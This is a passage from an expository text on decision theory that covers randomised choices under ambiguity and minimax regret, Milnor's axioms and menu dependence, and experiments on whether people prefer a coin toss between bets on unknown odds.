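For someone who thinks the unknown urn could contain any mixture, these chances of winning are 50% and 0%, so the toss is worth a 50δ% chance. They prefer it to white only if δ is above 0.98. Someone who is sure that between 40% and 60% of the balls are green prefers the toss if δ is above 0.9.

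Saito's model uses payoffs, but the same weighting can be applied to regret. When the contrast lies between −1 and 3, picking action 1 with probability 0.75 gives a largest expected regret of 0.75 before the draw and an average largest regret of 1.5 after it. A decision-maker should still randomise this way if δ is above two-thirds, and should pick action 1 outright if δ is below it. In this example, the objection from timing therefore either leaves the rule unchanged or rules out randomising, and never leads to a compromise probability.

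Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model Nature as picking a set of possible probability distributions before the person moves, and then one distribution from that set afterwards. Randomising protects against the first choice but not the second, so it may remove only part of the ambiguity.

### Why a Bayesian doesn't need the coin

Under any single prior, the coin's expected payoff is an average of the two actions' expected payoffs, so a Bayesian never needs to randomise. But the best action can depend on the prior, as in Savage's example of a group whose members disagree. Suppose the contrast is either 3 or −1, and committee members put the probability of 3 between 0.10 and 0.50. The table gives expected regret.

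| Probability that the contrast is 3 | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 1 with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In every row, one of the two actions does at least as well as randomising, so no member deciding alone would choose to randomise. But randomising reduces the committee's largest expected regret to 0.75, compared with 0.90 for action 1 and 1.50 for action 0. The best probability of choosing action 1 stays at 0.75 for any range of priors that extends on both sides of 0.25. If every member's prior is above 0.25, they all prefer action 1 and randomising has no benefit.

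A Bayesian may answer that the committee should settle on one prior, perhaps by averaging. This is easier to accept when a quantity is identified, because more data will then often bring the members together. But Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that the data never revise the part of a prior that concerns where the contrast lies within its interval. Two experts who disagree about that will still disagree after a million observations, so the choice of prior may determine the decision permanently.

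Kuzmics and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Kuzmics that if people who dislike ambiguity can commit to the result of a coin toss, and never choose an option when another is better in every state, then some Bayesian could have made the same choices. In Raiffa's example, that Bayesian considers green and yellow equally likely. For the minimax-regret rule, the Bayesian has the worst prior. An observer therefore can't tell from such choices alone whether someone has a prior or is guarding against the worst case.

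### Before and after seeing the data

With a single prior, the best plan made before seeing the data is also the best choice afterwards. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that with a set of priors, the best plan beforehand and the best choice afterwards generally differ, and that randomising can be optimal for either.

They apply this to the earlier problem of a health agency with a single estimate, where the true contrast may differ from the estimate's mean μ by up to k. The agency's prior gives μ an equal chance of being m or −m, for some positive m that the agency chooses. It has no prior for where the contrast lies between μ − k and μ + k, so it considers every prior consistent with these assumptions.

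Suppose first that the agency waits for the estimate and then minimises its largest expected regret. A positive estimate makes m more likely than −m, and a negative one does the reverse. If k is greater than m, the best share of patients to treat is

(k + m)/(2k) if the estimate is positive, and (k − m)/(2k) if it is negative.

These are the shares from the population formula for intervals centred on m and −m. With k = 2 and m = 1, the agency gives the drug to 75% of patients after a positive estimate and 25% after a negative one. It still randomises after seeing the data because the data can't show whether the contrast is above or below zero.

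Now suppose the agency has to choose its plan in advance. If (k + m)/(2k) is at least Φ(m/σ), the best plan is to follow the sign of the estimate without randomising. Otherwise, many plans are equally good. With k = 2, m = 1 and σ = 1, each of them treats an average of 75% of patients over repeated samples when μ is 1. Wherever the agency should randomise, the table uses a plan that treats one share of patients after a positive estimate and the remaining share after a negative one. Because sampling error makes the estimate negative in 16% of samples when μ is 1, this plan has to treat more than 75% of patients after a positive estimate.

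| k (with m = 1 and σ = 1) | Share treated after a positive estimate, plan made before the data | Share treated after a positive estimate, choice made after the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The two approaches agree only in the first row, where k is at most m. There the contrast has the same sign as μ, so partial identification doesn't matter.

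Banning randomisation doesn't always bring them together. With k = 2, an agency that chooses after seeing the data follows the sign of the estimate. If it has to set a cut-off in advance, it does better to adopt the drug only when the estimate is above 0.33, or alternatively whenever it is above −0.33. These two cut-offs are equally good, and both beat zero, though only slightly. Their largest average regret is 0.83, compared with 0.84 for a cut-off of zero and 0.75 for the best randomised plans. (With several estimates, the agency can reach 0.75 without a lottery by using irrelevant noise in the data as its coin.)

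The prior for μ is very crude. With k = 2, an agency that chooses after seeing the data treats 75% of patients whether the estimate is 0.1 or 10, because it assumes μ can't exceed 1. In practice, an estimate of 10 would be a good reason to reject the prior. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues chose this prior because it makes the problem solvable, and they expect similar results for richer sets of priors but have not proved them. Their example still refutes the general claim that nobody who judges regret after seeing the data would randomise. An analyst who wants to exclude lotteries needs another reason, such as the difficulty of running one.

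### Adding an option that nobody chooses

As with the two untested drugs earlier, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the minimax-regret choice among the others, and can even reverse a choice between two options. Suppose there are two possible states, and a decision-maker who may not randomise must choose between options a and b. The table shows what happens when option c is added.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
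|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| b | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| c | 0 | 10 | | 6 |

The decision-maker picks a when only a and b are available, but switches to b when c is added, even though the payoffs of a and b have not changed.

Allowing randomisation doesn't remove the problem. Without c, the best rule picks a with probability 4/7 and b with probability 3/7, and its largest expected regret is 1.71. With c, it picks a with probability 6/13 and c with probability 7/13, and its largest expected regret is 3.23. The rule therefore stops picking b once c is added, even though adding c makes b the choice when randomising is forbidden.

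Many decision theorists think that a choice between a and b should not depend on whether c is available, a requirement called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In practice, it prevents an official who wants b from getting it by adding c to the list.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that c is not irrelevant. Adding it raises the best payoff in state 2 from 6 to 10, so the maximum regret from picking a rises from 3 to 7. If regret measures the compensation that a policymaker would owe, as in Opocher's interpretation, a policymaker who picked a could owe more. An option that is not the best in any state doesn't change the regrets of the others. If c's payoffs were 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 10, adding it would leave the regrets of a and b the same.

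This defence works only if c is feasible. A planner should therefore decide which options are feasible before calculating regret, and report whether removing any unused option would change the choice. With only two options, as in most of the problems above, the objection is much weaker, but it can still arise if someone questions whether a third option belongs on the list.

### What each criterion gives up

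The other criteria also have weaknesses. In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor compared several criteria by the requirements, or *axioms*, each one satisfies. The table shows three of them. "Equal odds" means choosing the option with the highest average payoff across the listed states.

| Requirement | Equal odds | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't change how the others rank | Yes | Yes | No |
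| Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state doesn't change the choice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing the same state twice doesn't change the choice | No | Yes | Yes |

Options a and b are enough to show the two other failures. Maximin picks a, whose lowest payoff is 3, over b, whose lowest payoff is 2. Suppose a windfall adds 10 to both options in state 1. The payoffs become 16 and 3 for a, and 12 and 6 for b, so maximin switches to b. This is odd, since the decision-maker gets the windfall with either option. The windfall doesn't change the minimax-regret choice, because it raises the oracle's payoff in state 1 by the same amount.

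If we give every state equal probability, a has an average payoff of 4.5 and b has 4. If we then split state 2 into "state 2 on a weekday" and "state 2 at a weekend", with the same payoffs, the averages become 4 for a and 4.67 for b, and the choice switches from a to b. A Bayesian with considered probabilities would avoid this by splitting the probability of state 2 between the two new states, but would first need a way to arrive at that probability.

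No criterion can satisfy all three requirements if it also ranks every pair of options, treats the states alike and never prefers an option that is worse in every state. When nobody can defend a probability for each state, the third requirement is hard to abandon because the list of states is often arbitrary. The main choice is then whether to accept that the menu matters or that windfalls do.

Milnor also required that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either one. Maximin and minimax regret both meet this requirement, which is why they can favour randomising. Under a rule that gives every state equal probability, the mixture is exactly as good as either option, so randomising between them never brings a gain.

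These axioms support the minimax criteria less strongly when some states are worse than others whatever one does. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms lead to maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those states can also satisfy the axioms. Puppe and Schlag find a similar limit for minimax regret.

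Later researchers accept that the menu matters and look for something to replace independence. Takashi Hayashi (2008) gave axioms for people who anticipate regret but may consider some states likelier than others. Minimax regret with a set of priors is a special case. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, unifies several such models and extends one to menus that include randomised options. Stoye's main idea is to treat failures of independence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. On this view, menu dependence results from not having a single prior and need not be a mistake. Critics can accept the mathematics and still regard it as a reason to adopt a prior.

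### Do people want the coin?

Most economic models of ambiguity aversion imply that people who dislike unknown odds should like Raiffa's coin, or at least not mind it. Experiments can test this prediction, but they can't show whether randomising is reasonable. Their subjects also make small bets for themselves, which is quite different from choosing a treatment for a population.

In *Attitudes toward uncertainty and randomization*, Dominiak and Schnedler (2011) tested 90 people, mostly students, at the University of Mannheim. One urn held 10 white and 10 yellow balls, and another held 20 white and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Each participant valued tickets that paid out if a particular colour was drawn from a particular urn. They also valued a "chameleon ticket", for which a coin toss decided whether white or yellow from the unknown urn would pay out.

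To find the value of each ticket, the researchers offered 20 choices between the ticket and a certain payment, which rose in equal steps from one choice to the next. They paid out on every choice because paying for only one, picked at random, as many experiments do, could itself protect people against unknown odds.

The researchers excluded two people who made inconsistent choices, which left 88. They classified a person as liking the coin if that person valued the chameleon ticket above both single-colour tickets for the unknown urn, and as disliking the coin if that person valued the chameleon ticket below both.

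| Attitude to the coin | Prefer known odds | Neutral about the odds | Prefer unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like it | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral | 24 | 23 | 6 |
| Dislike it | 14 | 5 | 2 |

Of the 48 people who preferred known odds, only 10 liked the coin, while 14 disliked it. Among the 35 of them who valued white and yellow equally, for whom the models make the clearest prediction, six liked the coin, 17 were neutral and 12 disliked it. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that some people dislike complicated bets or the loss of control. The stakes may also have been too low for careful thought, since a winning ticket paid only 10 cents.

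Saito's model can describe all three groups, with a positive δ for those who like the coin, zero for those who are neutral and a negative value for those who dislike it. The description is compact but doesn't explain much, because the model doesn't predict who will have which value. Saito also mentions a field experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker that did find a preference for randomising.

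### Explaining the coin

People may ignore the coin because they haven't understood what it does. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who each made one choice for a $10 prize. The boxes were filled as described earlier, with 49 white balls out of 100 in the known box. Some students could choose only white, green or yellow, while others could also choose a coin toss between green and yellow. Another participant tossed the coin after drawing the balls, and the researchers then placed the bet. This dealt with both parts of the timing objection, because the student could not toss again and no ambiguity remained when the coin landed.

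Some students first watched two short videos. One explained that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball comes out. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown. Students without the coin option heard the same arguments about an imaginary coin.

| | White | Green or yellow | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin option, no videos | 45% | 55% | |
| No coin option, both videos | 58% | 42% | |
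| Coin option, no videos | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Coin option, both videos | 23% | 21% | 55% |

Among students who could choose the coin, the share who did so roughly doubled after they heard both sides. Each group had only about 55 to 60 students, so the rise in bets on white among students without the coin option could easily be due to chance, and the fall among those with it is statistically borderline. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people who think the problem through would want a way to commit to a random choice.

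The result gives some support to Raiffa's argument but doesn't establish that 55% of students wanted to randomise. Someone who considers green and yellow equally likely has no reason to prefer either colour to the coin, and might pick the coin anyway. The 23% who still chose white gave up only 10 cents on average, because the coin would have raised their chance of winning $10 by one percentage point.

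### Random payment as a hedge

People may benefit from randomisation without asking for it. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) studied this with 434 participants and two bags of two chips each. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, while the other could hold any combination of the two colours. A correct bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid unknown odds.

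In one group, each person picked a colour and then a bag, and half chose the known bag. In the other groups, people chose a bag for each colour, and a random draw decided which choice would count. In these groups, 25% to 29% chose the known bag for both colours. A person who chooses the unknown bag both times has a 50% chance of winning whichever chip comes out, so the random draw has the same effect as Raiffa's coin. The results suggest that about half of the people who disliked unknown odds took advantage of the draw.

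Choosing at random would also produce figures of 50% and 25%, and it would make all four combinations of bags equally common. But in one group of 87 people, 35 chose the unknown bag twice, and only 6 chose the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue.

The order of events made little difference. When the draw that decided which choice would count came before the chips, 29% chose the known bag both times, compared with 25% when it came afterwards, and the gap could easily be due to chance. According to the timing objection, more people should avoid the unknown bag when the draw comes first, because it then gives them no protection. Most people who used the draw as a hedge seem not to have reasoned this way.

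A smaller follow-up, which the pandemic cut short at 215 participants, tested whether people mentally toss a coin. If they do, and think Nature can respond to the result, they should be warier when the experimenter fills the unknown bag after they have chosen. Baillon and colleagues found no sign of this.
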